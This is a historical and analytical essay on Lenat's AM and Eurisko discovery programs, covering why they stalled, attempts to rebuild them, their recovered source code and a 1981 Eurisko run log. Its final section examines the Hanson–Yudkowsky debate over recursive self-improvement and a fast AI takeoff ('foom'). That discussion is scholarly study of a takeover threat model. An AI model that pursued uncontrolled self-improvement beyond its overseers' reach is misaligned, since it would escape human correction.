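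In another run Lenat added a concept, the Cartesian product, which pairs every item in one set with every item in another. A set of three and a set of two give six pairs, so on bags of Ts the operation amounts to multiplication. AM found multiplication this way first, gave it an even higher worth than usual, and stayed with it longer. Lenat called AM "minimally competent", meaning that it looked much less intelligent if he removed any knowledge and slightly smarter if he added some. He suspected that AM would eventually make up for a missing concept such as Equal if it ran longer, but its runs were too short to show this. Both experiments suggest that AM depended heavily on its starting stock of mathematics, but they are not evidence about the everyday knowledge whose absence Lenat and Feigenbaum later blamed for the stall.

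The most ambitious experiment tested whether the heuristics were as general as their labels implied. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had pointed out that calling a group of rules "operation heuristics" does not make them relevant to every operation. Lenat gave AM definitions of points, lines, angles and triangles, and of a test of equality for each. He also specified the kinds of input and output for each test, but added no heuristics. The work took him about twenty hours.

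AM found examples of all the new concepts. It then defined parallel lines and congruent and similar triangles, and it kept arriving by new paths at a relation that has no common name. In this relation, which Lenat calls "timberline", two triangles share an angle and the sides opposite that angle are parallel. AM also found a use for Goldbach's conjecture. Any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles whose sizes in degrees are each 0, 1 or a prime number. For 117 degrees, 3 + 113 gives 116.

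Lenat describes AM as almost as productive in geometry as in its original field, but by his own measure it climbed one level in geometry and two in number theory. The result supports his 1976 claim that the heuristics were general. It also counts slightly against a strict version of the representation explanation, since Lisp has no special connection to geometry. But the definitions were short, and AM's main results were looser versions of the equality tests, the same kind of step that had produced Same-size. Lenat tried only one new field, also within mathematics, and judged the results himself. He acknowledges in a footnote that the generality of the heuristics might be "a very good illusion".

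### The experiment AM could not run

The obvious test of Lenat's first explanation would be to run AM without heuristics. Lenat writes that AM would "just sit there", because heuristics are its only source of tasks. Other search programs, such as chess programs, had a separate part that listed every legal move, and used heuristics to prune the list.

Lenat did not systematically test the effect of removing a few heuristics at a time. Each trial would have taken an hour or two of computing. Many heuristics were combined in large pieces of code, so he couldn't trace how much each one contributed. He had added some to fix a specific problem, and AM had never used others, so he expected to learn little from removing either kind.

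He suggested rewriting AM instead. The program created concepts in only a few ways, so someone could build a purely syntactic generator from them and turn the heuristics into filters on its output. They could then remove all the filters and see what the generator produced by itself. "There might be a few surprises down that path," he wrote.

### Dietterich's fourth explanation

Eleven years later, in a post of October 1987, Tom Dietterich predicted what such an experiment would find. He listed the explanations that Lenat and his co-authors had given by then: the heuristics, the fit between Lisp and mathematics, and the need for a massive store of everyday knowledge. He complained that nobody had rigorously tested any of them. His own hypothesis, which he said he was testing, was that AM's operators for forming concepts generated a space "dense in interesting mathematical concepts".

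If the space is dense enough, a program will almost certainly find something good. Dietterich infers that the heuristics were unimportant and that any representation would have worked as well as Lisp functions. He also considers further knowledge of the world irrelevant, because AM succeeded without it. This last argument concerns only AM's success, whereas Lenat and Feigenbaum had used missing knowledge mainly to explain why the programs stopped. Dietterich does not explain in his post how a dense space would account for that.

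He writes that a brute-force search with the same operators would take only polynomially more computation than AM's search, not exponentially more. If a program can extend each concept in ten ways, a concept two steps from the start is one of 100 candidates, and a concept six steps away is one of a million. A guided program that tried all ten extensions of one well-chosen concept at each step would reach the concept six steps away after 60 candidates. Brute force is practical only if the good concepts are close to the start or many of the candidates are duplicates.

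Lenat's experiments provide some evidence on this question but don't settle it. When he fixed every worth at 200, AM fell further and further behind its normal pace, and he blamed exponential growth in the number of tasks. But polynomial growth would also have slowed AM increasingly, and he published no series of timings that could distinguish the two. Choosing tasks at random from the whole agenda slowed AM by a factor of at least 100, which shows that guidance mattered a good deal in practice.

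Dietterich's evidence on representation is his claim that AM "very rarely" used mutation operators, which can be roughly checked against the log of AM's best run. AM tried to generalize or specialize a concept in seven of the 256 tasks and succeeded in five. Two of the five narrowed the definitions of sets and bags, and two produced variants of multiplication and addition, such as multiplying by 2 or adding only primes. In the fifth, the task on Equal, AM cut a line out of a function. In nearly all the other tasks, AM looked for examples, checked them, or applied, restricted or combined whole operations. Lenat left some of the more boring tasks out of the log, so the true share of mutations was probably lower.

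AM edited code as rarely as Dietterich said, at least in this run. The representation may still have been important, because the one deletion led to numbers. AM may also have relied on mutation more often in geometry, where it mostly loosened tests of equality.

It is unclear what became of Dietterich's test. Sims and Bresina discuss this line of research in *Purposive Discovery of Operators* (1992) but mention no result from the test. The evidence Dietterich could cite in 1987 came from someone else's work.

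### Shen's functional transformations

Wei-Min Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a program that applied a few operators by brute force. He described it in a 1987 technical report, which an online archive lists as Shen (2000), *Functional transformations in AI discovery systems*, and in a 1990 journal article. A functional transformation, such as composition, takes a function and returns another function. The idea goes back to the computer scientist John Backus. Sims and Bresina call Shen's version an elegant and parsimonious account of how AM discovered operators.

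Dietterich does not list Shen's transformations, but AM had some of its own that show how such a search can work. One of them, called Repeat, takes an operation and a bag. It starts with one item of the bag and applies the operation to each of the others in turn, carrying the result along. Here it is on the bag (2 2 2), with a different operation each time:

| Operation that Repeat applies | Running result | What the new function does |
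|---|---|---|
| addition | 2, 4, 6 | multiplication: 3 × 2 |
| multiplication | 2, 4, 8 | exponentiation: 2 × 2 × 2 |
| exponentiation | 2, 4, 16 | iterated exponentiation: 2 to the power 2² |

Each row's new function is the operation that the next row repeats. A program can therefore get from addition to iterated exponentiation by applying one transformation three times, without examining the definition of addition. In its best run, AM took the first two steps using a transformation closely related to Repeat.

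According to Dietterich, Shen's operators recovered addition, doubling, halving, subtraction, multiplication, squaring, square roots, exponentiation, division, logarithms and iterated exponentiation. Repeat and two other transformations that AM also had, Coalesce and Inversion, are enough to get from addition to the rest. Coalesce uses one input twice, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Inversion turns doubling into halving, addition into subtraction and exponentiation into logarithms.

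This lets us estimate how dense such a space is near its starting point. Applying the three transformations to addition gives doubling, subtraction and multiplication, all on Dietterich's list. Applying them again to those three functions gives nine candidates, of which four are new entries on the list: halving, squaring, exponentiation and division. A third round gives 27 candidates and three new entries: square roots, logarithms and iterated exponentiation. The share of candidates that are new entries falls from all, to four in nine, to one in nine. The count is crude, because it leaves out respectable functions that Dietterich does not mention, such as raising a number to its own power, and includes combinations that make no sense, such as coalescing a function with only one input. Still, it suggests how the same operators could produce many good results early on and then stall, with no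 change in heuristics or representation.

Shen's result is the best support for Dietterich's hypothesis, because the search yielded much of AM's arithmetic without most of AM's heuristics or any code editing. But Dietterich doesn't say how many other functions the search produced, so nobody can tell how dense the space was. The list contains only operations on numbers, with no divisors, primes or conjectures. It also lacks the idea of number itself, which was the hardest step for AM. And a person recognized the famous functions in the output, as AM's user had done.

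### Other representations

Sims and Bresina, of NASA's Ames Research Center, looked into using Shen's transformations to rediscover multiplication for a different kind of number. They thought the transformations would not work there, though they called this opinion "by no means a proof". In their view, both AM and Shen's program depend on storing each number as a bag of Ts. Joining two bags then adds the numbers, whereas joining 12 and 34 in decimal notation gives 1234. Bags of Ts also suit only small numbers, since a billion would take a billion Ts.

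This contradicts Dietterich's view that any representation would have worked, but it doesn't quite support Lenat and Brown's view either. Their argument was mainly about the Lisp code in which AM wrote its definitions, while Sims and Bresina are talking about the data that the code works on. A program in another language could store numbers as bags of Ts just as easily.

They were interested in Conway numbers, which the mathematician John Conway invented. These numbers include infinite and infinitesimal numbers as well as ordinary ones. A Conway number consists of two sets of earlier Conway numbers, a left set whose members are all smaller than the number and a right set whose members are all larger. For example, 2 has 0 and 1 in its left set and nothing in its right set. A definition of multiplication must specify how to build the two sets of the product. Conway wrote that he found the formula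 only after several weeks of hard thought.

Sims and Bresina's program generated candidate expressions for the two sets in order of complexity and tested each on products of ordinary whole numbers. One candidate builds the right set of a product by multiplying a right member of one number by a right member of the other. It passes on 2 × 3, because neither number has any right members. But −1 is a right member of −2, and −2 is a right member of −3, so for −2 × −3 the candidate puts 2 in the right set. The members of that set must be larger than the product, 6, so the program rejects the candidate. The program found Conway's definition after testing 3,468 candidates in about an hour. The theorem prover meant to verify the result was not powerful enough.

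The program could prune so sharply because Sims and Bresina required the new operation to agree with ordinary multiplication. This favours the view that specific knowledge makes discovery possible, and it shows that a search can succeed in a representation quite unlike AM's. It is less informative about open-ended discovery, because AM had no such goal.

Susan Epstein's 1987 program, Graph Theorist, explored graph theory, the mathematics of networks of points and links. Sims and Bresina report that an elegant representation let it generate only provably correct properties. AM tested its conjectures after generating them and could not prove them, so at best it failed to find a counterexample. In Epstein's program, the notation did much of the filtering. This supports the idea that a good representation can save a great deal of search, even without a link between Lisp and arithmetic. But her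 program differed from AM in its field, its notation and its use of proof, so it cannot show how much of AM's success came from its notation.

### General rules and learned interest

Simon Colton published HR in 2000 with Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh. It replaced AM's 243 heuristics with a small set of general production rules for making concepts and a few measures for ranking them. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) adopted this design for FERMAT. FERMAT has nine rules for definitions and four for conjectures, and it passes the conjectures to an automatic theorem prover.

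None of the rules is specific to numbers. The rule Exists turns the relation "y is x times z" into "there is some z such that y is x times z", which means that x divides y. The rule Size counts how many x satisfy this, giving the number of divisors of y. Fixing the count at 2 leaves the primes.

Tsoukalas and colleagues kept the rules the same and changed the measure of interestingness that the program uses to choose what to build on, a controlled comparison that AM never had. They listed 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory textbook and counted how many the program reached in 60-second runs. They made a similar list of 67 items for a finite field, a number system with 27 elements. The table gives the average number of items reached from three starting points.

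| How the program judged interest | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's comprehensibility measure | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Measures written by GPT-4o, average of 64 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Evolved measures (FunSearch) | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved measures with reusable parts (EvoAbstract) | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

In the last two rows, a language model wrote small scoring programs, and the system kept the best and asked the model for variations on them. EvoAbstract also saved useful fragments of the best programs for later use. The evolved scoring programs reached two to five times as many items as random choice. This counts against Dietterich's claim that heuristics are unimportant, at least for those that decide what to pursue. Random choice still found four or five textbook items a minute from the first two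 starting points, so some items in the space are easy to find.

The comprehensibility measure, which gives higher scores to concepts that took fewer steps to construct, did best among HR's measures. This agrees with Lenat's argument that brevity matters when a program searches without understanding, and the evidence comes from a notation other than Lisp. But people who knew number theory designed FERMAT's notation, so it may fit the subject as well as AM's bags did.

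A serious limitation is that Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved the measures by rewarding them for reaching the same items on which they then scored them. A measure could therefore do well by encoding the route to that particular textbook's contents, which is what sceptics suspected of Lenat's rules. The program also stalled. Starting from basic arithmetic, it could reach primes, on which many of the later items depend, but by then it had accumulated so many other concepts that the valuable next steps were hard to find. The best measures also overvalued equality, which filled the theory with empty statements, although Equal had been indispensable to AM at the start.

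GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, wrote measures that on average did little better than chance. In *A Matter of Interest*, Tenenbaum, Jamnik and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rate mathematics problems directly, and compared the ratings with those of online participants who had studied college mathematics and of International Mathematical Olympiad competitors. Many of the models broadly agreed with people about which problems were interesting, but their ratings were distributed differently from human ones, and the models matched people's reasons only weakly. A language model could perhaps replace some of Lenat's judgement at the terminal, but not reliably.

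Lenat's first explanation of the stall was that each new field needs its own heuristics. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested a related idea about the rules that judge value. He looked at which theorems in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, contributors mark as main results, include in lists of important theorems, or call by a name. He then measured how well various features of a theorem predict these choices. The score is the chance that a method ranks a chosen theorem above one that was not chosen, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

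For main results, a combination of about 15 features of the statement and proof scored 0.783. The best-known single measures scored lower. The length of the proof relative to the statement, for example, scored 0.685. A language model that saw only the statement scored 0.759, and combining the two methods scored 0.813. Including how often later theorems used a result did not improve the predictions. Gangloff also fitted separate weights for each branch of mathematics, such as algebra or probability, but these predicted the choices no better than a single set of weights, and slightly worse on main results.

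If that holds for programs like AM, a change of field would not have made AM's standards of interest obsolete, and the heuristics it lacked in number theory were more likely rules for finding things than rules for judging them. But results about theorems are only weak evidence about AM. Someone had already thought every theorem in Mathlib worth writing down, while AM had to separate worthwhile concepts, such as primes, from ones such as composition composed with itself. Much of the predictive power of Gangloff's features also comes from the proof, and AM had no proofs.

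## Attempts to rebuild the programs

Ken Haase began rebuilding Eurisko at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory around 1985 and named his version Cyrano. He worked from Lenat's publications, a few conversations with Lenat, and some hours using Eurisko at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory. His prototype copied most of Eurisko's control structure and its way of representing concepts, and Haase writes that it "duplicated about half of AM's reported performance". Starting from operations on sets, Cyrano reached numbers and several operations on them.

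This is some evidence that AM's arithmetic did not depend on a trick hidden in Lenat's code, a possibility Ritchie and Hanna's critique had left open. But Haase does not list the results that made up his half. He could also ask Lenat questions and watch Eurisko run, so someone with only the thesis might have got less far.

Small differences between Lenat's own accounts could have stopped such a person. According to Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, AM found the test for equal length by loosening set equality. In the log of AM's best run, it loosened list equality. One natural way to define set equality is:

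```
SET-EQUAL(x, y)
  x is empty:   true if y is empty
  otherwise:    CAR x is in y, and SET-EQUAL(CDR x, y without CAR x)
```

Deleting the test "CAR x is in y" gives a function that ignores length and tests whether y is a subset of x. It accepts the pair {A, B, C} and {A, B} but rejects {A, B} and {X, Y}. CANONIZE cannot use it, because two sets with the same standard form match in both directions, and the subset relation usually holds in only one. The step to numbers depended on how Lenat had written a definition as well as on the concept it defined, which fits his view that representation mattered.

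### A fit that has to survive every round

Lenat and Brown explained AM's success by the close match between the form of its Lisp code and the code's meaning, which Haase calls "tightness". Haase accepts their analysis but considers it incomplete, because each concept AM added changed the language it was searching in, and so what it could build next. Lisp gave AM a good match at the start, but the match also had to survive each round of new concepts. Haase therefore attributes both AM's success and its stall at least as much to the mechanisms that formed concepts as to the starting language.

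AM's numbers illustrate how a fit can weaken. Suppose a program explores by making small changes to lists:

| Change | Effect on the list (A B C) | Effect on the number (T T T) |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the items | a different list | the same number |
| Replace an item | a different list | no longer a number |
| Add or delete an item | a different list | the next number up or down |

All three changes produce new lists, but only adding or deleting an item produces a new number. The programming language is the same in both columns.

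### Modularity, consistency and closure

Haase set out several requirements that a program must meet to keep the fit.

Modularity means that each concept-forming step has explicit inputs and outputs that the rest of the program can use. Haase's example is the rule that makes a new concept from the overlap between two classes. AM had the concept of numbers that are the sum of two primes in only one way. It found that some of these numbers are themselves prime and made a concept of the overlap. (An odd prime can be the sum of two primes only if one of them is 2, so the overlap consists of the larger members of twin primes, such as 5, 7, 13 and 19.) The new concept has its own definition, which any other rule can look up.

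Consistency means that a step can be applied to its own products. The rule that restricts an operation to a narrower class of inputs is consistent in this sense. Addition restricted to primes is still an operation, so AM can look for examples of it, study its results, or restrict it again to odd primes. Haase connects this rule with Goldbach's conjecture.

In 1987 Haase stated the demand more simply as closure, meaning that the process that forms concepts must be able to take its own products as inputs. He uses primes as an example and credits AM's discovery of them to the rule about overlapping classes. Lenat and Harris (1977), in *Designing a Rule System That Searches for Scientific Discoveries*, instead credit a rule about extreme cases, which AM applied to the divisors of numbers, and the log supports their account. Closure holds on either account, because both rules can take a class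 of numbers as input and produce another. AM formed the concept of twin primes this way, starting from primes.

Closure is not enough to keep a search productive. Composition satisfies it, since the composition of two functions is a function, yet it produced some of AM's worst concepts. Haase expected most search paths to be unproductive even in a program that met his requirements. Such a program would need heuristics to choose among the paths, and would have to revise those heuristics as its concepts changed.

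That was Lenat's plan for Eurisko too, but he and Haase wanted to revise heuristics for different purposes. Lenat had hoped that higher-level heuristics would repair the rules whenever AM's concepts outgrew them. Haase thought this had mostly failed, and that Eurisko ended up relying on general rules that had suited many fields from the start. Cyrano would have such rules built in and use higher-level heuristics mainly to choose promising directions.

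### Why AM used CANONIZE only once

CANONIZE took AM from lists to numbers, but Haase thinks its design ruled out a second use. It could recognize only a few kinds of equivalence, which it found by making simple changes to lists, such as reordering, adding, deleting or altering items. Same-size doesn't depend on the order or identity of the items, so these tests were enough to find the standard form for same-size lists, a bag of Ts. But a bag of Ts has almost no structure left to test.

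For the relation "leaves the same remainder when divided by 3", a standard form for 7 would be 1, which CANONIZE would reach by removing Ts three at a time. Reordering the Ts changes nothing, replacing one gives something that is not a number, and adding or deleting one changes the remainder. None of these results suggests that the number three matters. AM never mastered remainders, and Haase names modular numbers, which are classes of numbers with the same remainder, as something a better version of CANONIZE could reach.

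Haase also criticizes CANONIZE for using a fact without recording it. Same-size is an equivalence relation, meaning that it divides lists into separate groups whose members are all related to each other. Because CANONIZE did not record this, neither AM's other rules nor the user could make use of it. A recorded test for equivalence would have helped in other ways too, such as ruling out the version of Equal with AND changed to OR, for which no standard form exists.

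Another possible reason AM used CANONIZE only once is that the operation needs both a strict predicate and a looser version of it, and AM seldom generalized or specialized anything. To apply CANONIZE to the relation about remainders, AM would first have had to invent that relation, which no small deletion from Equal produces. Haase's diagnosis explains why CANONIZE would have failed on most relations between numbers, but AM may never have applied it to one, so a better CANONIZE might not have been used more often.

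### Classes in place of tokens

Cyrano represents each concept as a type in a single network, ordered from general to specific. For any relation, it can map an item to the class of everything related to that item. Under Same-size, (A B) and (X Y) both map to the class of all lists with two members. That class replaces AM's token (T T), and because it is a type, the program can apply the same methods to it as to any other type.

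Haase intended operations on the original items to carry over to the classes. Appending a two-member list to a three-member list always gives a five-member list, so appending becomes addition. This works only if the size of the result does not depend on which lists of the given sizes one picks. Cyrano could test this because it represents a conjecture as two classes, a test class and a confirmation class, and the conjecture holds if everything in the first is also in the second. For appending, the test class would contain pairs of append operations with inputs of matching sizes, and the confirmation class would contain pairs with outputs of the same size.

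Intersection fails this check because the sizes of two sets do not determine the size of their intersection. The sets {A, B} and {A, C} share one member, while {A, B} and {C, D} share none. AM could get the minimum of two numbers by intersecting bags of Ts, and subtraction from bag-difference, because all the items in such bags are the same. Cyrano's more careful numbers would have ruled out this route to both operations, although the program could still have reached subtraction by inverting addition. The token that Haase criticized as a poor representation of number may have made some of AM's arithmetic easier to find.

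Cyrano also tested a relation on a random sample before using it to form classes. It discarded relations whose classes were too large relative to the sample, since such classes overlap heavily and do little to distinguish the items. Haase thought these relations might be useful in other ways, such as ordering the items.

### One step to multiplication, five to divisors

Haase estimated how far two of AM's discoveries were from its starting concepts. He put multiplication one syntactic step away and Divisors-Of, the operation that lists a number's divisors, five steps away. He said an exhaustive search would eventually have found both.

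The size of that search depends on how many ways each concept can be extended. With three ways, the fifth round from 115 starting concepts would contain 115 × 3⁵ = 27,945 candidates. With ten ways, it would contain 11.5 million. AM needed almost no search to reach multiplication. But it carried out about 200 tasks in a typical run, so it could hardly have reached Divisors-Of without guidance, though the guidance need not have been very good.

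Lenat claimed in his handbook article that AM did much better than a blind search through the legal mathematical definitions and propositions. Haase's estimate does not contradict this, because he counts steps made with AM's own operations, and most legal definitions are more than a few such steps from any concept AM had. But the estimate shows how much AM depended on its choice of operations, before any heuristic selected a task.

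Haase draws a different lesson from the short distances. He thinks AM's achievement was to define numbers and primes and to identify primes as interesting, since these concepts gave AM a reason to look at multiplication and divisors. An operation that copies one bag for every item in another is of little interest until the bags are numbers. On this view, AM deserves credit for forming and judging concepts rather than for searching. Lenat deserves some of the credit too, because Haase writes that the intermediate concepts allowed Lenat to connect AM's results with known mathematics.

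### How far Cyrano got

Haase abandoned the design of his prototype and started again with the network of types. In April 1986 the new version was still under development, and he expected results within six months. In March 1987 he wrote that Cyrano had not advanced far enough for him to learn how to prune the space of possible concepts. He still expected the new CANONIZE to find classes among its own classes "when CYRANO makes sufficient progress".

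The case for closure therefore rested on his analysis of AM and his experience with the prototype. Haase did not yet have a program that met his requirements and had also got past the point where AM stalled. His explanation is more specific than Lenat's about which parts of AM failed, and it predicts that a program with a closed CANONIZE would use it repeatedly, but neither version of Cyrano had tested this.

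### The recovered source code

In his thesis, Lenat listed where AM was stored on Stanford's computers and added, "if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" In November 2023 White_Flame, a Lisp programmer, returned to this passage, searched for the file names, and found them in SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's archive of files from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Lenat's directories in the archive, which were password-protected until his death, contain AM, Eurisko and files connected with Traveller.

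A user called seveno4 then ran Eurisko in Medley, a revived version of the Interlisp system. The published instructions for running Lenat's program are to compile the file, load it, and call Eurisko with a number from 0 to 100 that controls how much it prints. They include no results. In *eurisko lives*, a thread on a Traveller forum, a player reports that the people working on the code had promised to release the Traveller material later. Enough of Eurisko survives to run, but nobody seems to have published an analysis of what it does when left running or how many of its mutations are useful.

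AM is harder to revive. It ran on a PDP-10 computer with 256k words of memory, and a 1975 release of Interlisp took up 140k of that. white-flame notes that one of the files named in the thesis had since become two, and that the file CON6 is much newer than the rest, so a working copy may need an older version from the archive. The repository contains no report of the program running.

### A Eurisko run from March 1981

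The archive also holds records of Lenat's own Eurisko runs. A log that Lenat (1981) made on 20 March 1981, about three months before he began entering the concepts for the Traveller fleets, covers 118 tasks. Eurisko started by collecting 200 perfect squares, 78 primes, 200 even numbers and 200 odd numbers. Primes were already one of its concepts, so finding examples of them was routine.

At task 17, Eurisko turns to the heuristic H1, which recommends looking for narrower versions of anything that mostly produces trash but sometimes does very well. H1 fits its own description, so Eurisko tries to specialize it by picking one of its slots and changing something there. Eurisko goes on to try the same with four other concepts, three of which are slots. It makes 17 attempts in all. In eight of them it reports that it can't find a meaningful specialization, and in the other nine it creates a new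 version:

| What Eurisko changed | New versions |
|---|---|
| The worth of a slot, from 300 to 26, 283 or 272 | 3 |
| A reference to H1 in H1's code, replaced with the name of one of its new versions | 2 |
| H1's short English label, by deleting two words | 1 |
| A number in H1's printing code, from 13 to 9 | 1 |
| H1's first test, from any recorded applications to direct ones | 1 |
| The classification of the slot called Worth | 1 |

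At most three of the nine changes, the new first test and the two edits to references, affect what a heuristic would do. The code that Eurisko printed for one of those edits also has H1 looking for sub-slots instead of specializations. Eurisko searched twice for applications of each of the five new versions of H1, and the log records none.

Lenat later said that edits to small, labelled slots made sense almost every time. The edits in this log are tidy and none visibly breaks anything, but few amount to a new idea. The log is from one night early in Eurisko's development, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate reliably. It does show an ordinary stretch of mutation, whereas Lenat's published examples are mostly notable successes and failures.

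The log also shows that someone, presumably Lenat, interrupted Eurisko during task 118 to edit two heuristics. One of them, H2, gets rid of concepts that keep creating others with no applications. The recovered code contains heuristics that Lenat revised by hand, perhaps many times, as well as those Eurisko wrote. Separating the two would require comparing dated versions of the files.

### Tests that the code would allow

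Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, revived two versions of the Logic Theorist, an earlier program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon that searched for proofs in logic. People had only ever executed the version published in 1956 by hand. On a computer, it went into an endless loop because it tried to replace a variable with an expression containing the same variable. Moews had to supply several missing instructions and add a way to print the proofs.

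The 1963 version proved a theorem that the original builders of the Logic Theorist had said their program could not prove. It did so because one of its rules was wrong. The rule correctly let the program conclude "q or s" from "q or r" and "r implies s", but it also allowed the same step with other connectives in place of "or". For example, "q if and only if s" does not follow from "q if and only if r" and "r implies s". The proof used "or", so the step was sound, and a printout of the result would not have revealed the faulty rule. The mistake made the program look more capable than the version the original builders had described.

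Running AM again could produce similar surprises, especially since its surviving files come from different dates. Even if a revived AM found the concept of prime numbers, this would not prove that the 1976 program found it the same way. Moews and Shrager compared their runs with published results theorem by theorem, and researchers could similarly check AM against its thesis log task by task.

AM picks examples at random, and Lenat published its best run, so nobody knows how often the program reaches the concept of number at all. Once a rebuilt AM matched the log reasonably well, its builders could run it a thousand times from the same starting concepts, with no user to name anything or supply faster algorithms. Those runs would show how often AM gets there and how much the original discoveries depended on the user.

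The same runs could settle the disagreement about mutation. AM could record which operation created each concept and how long its definition was, which Lenat's counts of good concepts leave out. If mathematicians then rated the concepts blind, their ratings would show whether good concepts become rarer as definitions grow, as Lenat and Brown's argument implies, and whether most good concepts come from operations such as composition and inversion, as Dietterich's argument implies.

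Researchers could test Haase's diagnosis by replacing CANONIZE with a version that forms explicit classes and leaving the rest of AM unchanged. If the new version also ran only once, AM probably lacked suitable relations for it to work on. If it ran repeatedly but AM stalled at the same point, the lack of closure was a real defect but did not cause the stall.

The most useful test of Eurisko would compare its heuristics with random choice. The program could run twice, editing the same slots with the same operations, with H1 and its relatives choosing what to change in the first run and a random number generator choosing in the second. For a fair comparison, both runs would have to start from the same files and allow no edits by hand.

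## What AM and Eurisko can support in arguments about self-improving AI

Since 2008, people have used Eurisko as an example in arguments about "foom", the term both sides use for an AI quickly making itself far more capable. Schlak (2026) takes up the question in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article for the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, and writes that some companies see a breakthrough approaching and are raising hundreds of millions. Eurisko is relevant because it could edit its own rules and ran for thousands of hours, and because its builder described what happened.

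### Yudkowsky and Hanson on Eurisko

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated self-improving AI on a blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their posts. Yudkowsky expected an AI would at some point go far beyond human ability within weeks or hours. Hanson mainly doubted that a single project could pull so far ahead of everyone else.

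Yudkowsky discusses Eurisko mainly in *Recursion, Magic*, a post of 25 November. He calls Eurisko perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and considers it more recursive than evolution or human beings because its rules could change the rules that changed rules. It still "ran out of steam". He thinks this happened because its edits were either blind or came from simple rules, and because it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

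He describes self-improvement with k, a number borrowed from nuclear physics that measures how much further improvement each improvement leads to. His example of a low k is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into fast machine code, applied to itself. If it makes itself 20% faster and, unrealistically, turns the extra speed into further optimization at the same rate, the next round adds 4 points and the one after that 0.8, so the total never passes 25%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2. AM's equivalent of k is its hit rate multiplied by the number of attempts per concept, and in both cases the process dies out if the number is below 1.

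A stall shows only that k was below 1, not how far below. Yudkowsky compares a chain reaction in which each neutron leads to 0.9994 new ones with a reaction in which each leads to 1.0006. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, after 10,000 rounds the weaker reaction is down to two or three and the stronger has about 400,000. If Eurisko was just below the threshold, a little more of almost anything might have kept it going. But it seems to have been far below, at least on the night logged in March 1981, since none of the five new versions of the heuristic H1 found an application.

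In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, posted on 1 December, Yudkowsky cites Eurisko as a process that "flatlines". By his account, it changed some of its metaheuristics (rules that act on rules), which then worked noticeably better and made a few more changes before the opportunities ran out. He thinks self-improvement will nearly always either die away like this or explode, because a steady pace would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

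Lenat's reports only partly match this description. His figures for Eurisko count discoveries and hours but don't compare a metaheuristic before and after an edit. Yudkowsky's example of an improved rule, the change from looking at extreme cases to looking near them, came from the Traveller work, during which Lenat regularly deleted rules he disliked. "Flatlines" also implies a curve. The falling share of good concepts that Lenat reported for AM gives a rough one, but there is no curve for Eurisko, and its record ends at about the time Lenat moved to Cyc.

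The closest thing to a documented stall in Eurisko was minor. In one run, the program split its games agenda in two, one for Traveller and one for all other games. Lenat reports that the Traveller agenda shrank as Eurisko ran out of things to try, and that days later the program merged it back into the games agenda. This was an orderly end to work on one subject after a great success.

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky in *I Heart Cyc*, also on 1 December. Yudkowsky had written that Lenat was "wasting his life" on Cyc, and Hanson objected that Lenat had his own theory of why Eurisko slowed down. In Hanson's summary, Lenat concluded that architecture is overrated and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson quotes a 1993 article in which Lenat and R. V. Guha argue that one can get only so far with "empty AIR", their abbreviation for architecture, implementation and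 representation, and that someone eventually has to supply the content. Hanson adds that if they are right, a sudden takeoff that starts from a better architecture is less plausible.

Hanson also argues that anyone who thinks Lenat built the best AI system ever should take Lenat's conclusion seriously. This is a fair reply to Yudkowsky, who relied on Lenat for nearly everything else he knew about Eurisko. The argument is weaker as evidence, because Lenat had already given two other explanations, and by 1993 he had spent nine years on the project that this explanation justified.

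A reply to someone else's 2009 LessWrong post, *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, complicates Yudkowsky's position and appears to be his own. It treats Eurisko as a first step in imprecise self-modification, in which people throw together whatever works until the program is clever enough to take off, though Eurisko itself had not gone far enough to be dangerous. It says a safe AI instead requires a precise theory of the intelligence doing the modifying. On this view, deep understanding is necessary for safety but not necessarily for power. Citing Yudkowsky for the claim that self-improvement cannot start without architectural insight therefore goes beyond what he wrote.

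### The case for missing architecture

That stronger claim is still worth examining, because Eurisko's history seems to support it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Eurisko could edit its heuristics, its slots and its control loop.
2. The change that made heuristics editable, dividing them among small slots, was Lenat's idea.
3. Eurisko's own changes to its representation stayed within his scheme, and its changes to the control loop always caused bugs.
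4. A program that can edit everything therefore still depends on its builders for ideas about how to organize it, and it stalls when it has used up those ideas.

Yudkowsky supports the second step by citing Lenat's claim that most of the conceptual effort in Eurisko went into representing heuristics so that they could modify each other without breaking. Lenat gives the program a little more credit, writing that the fit between the new language and the study of heuristics arose "partly by design and partly by evolution".

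The third step is the weak one, because Eurisko did create new kinds of slot. It also reorganized its agendas. One rule split any agenda with more than four times the average number of tasks. Another rule identified groups of concepts that came up often in one agenda's tasks and rarely in the others, and drew the new boundaries around those groups.

This grouping rule resembles what Lenat did when he moved actions that many heuristics shared into slots of their own. Both involve finding what a set of items have in common and giving it a separate place, so the program already contained a crude version of Lenat's idea. But the rule only had to count existing names, while Lenat had to recognize that separate stretches of code were doing the same job, which Eurisko probably had no way to detect.

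Someone who favours the architectural explanation can dismiss the new slots and agendas as minor and count only changes as large as the ones Lenat made. That may be the right standard, but it needs a definition of a large change that does not depend on who made it. Otherwise, every change Eurisko made would automatically count as minor.

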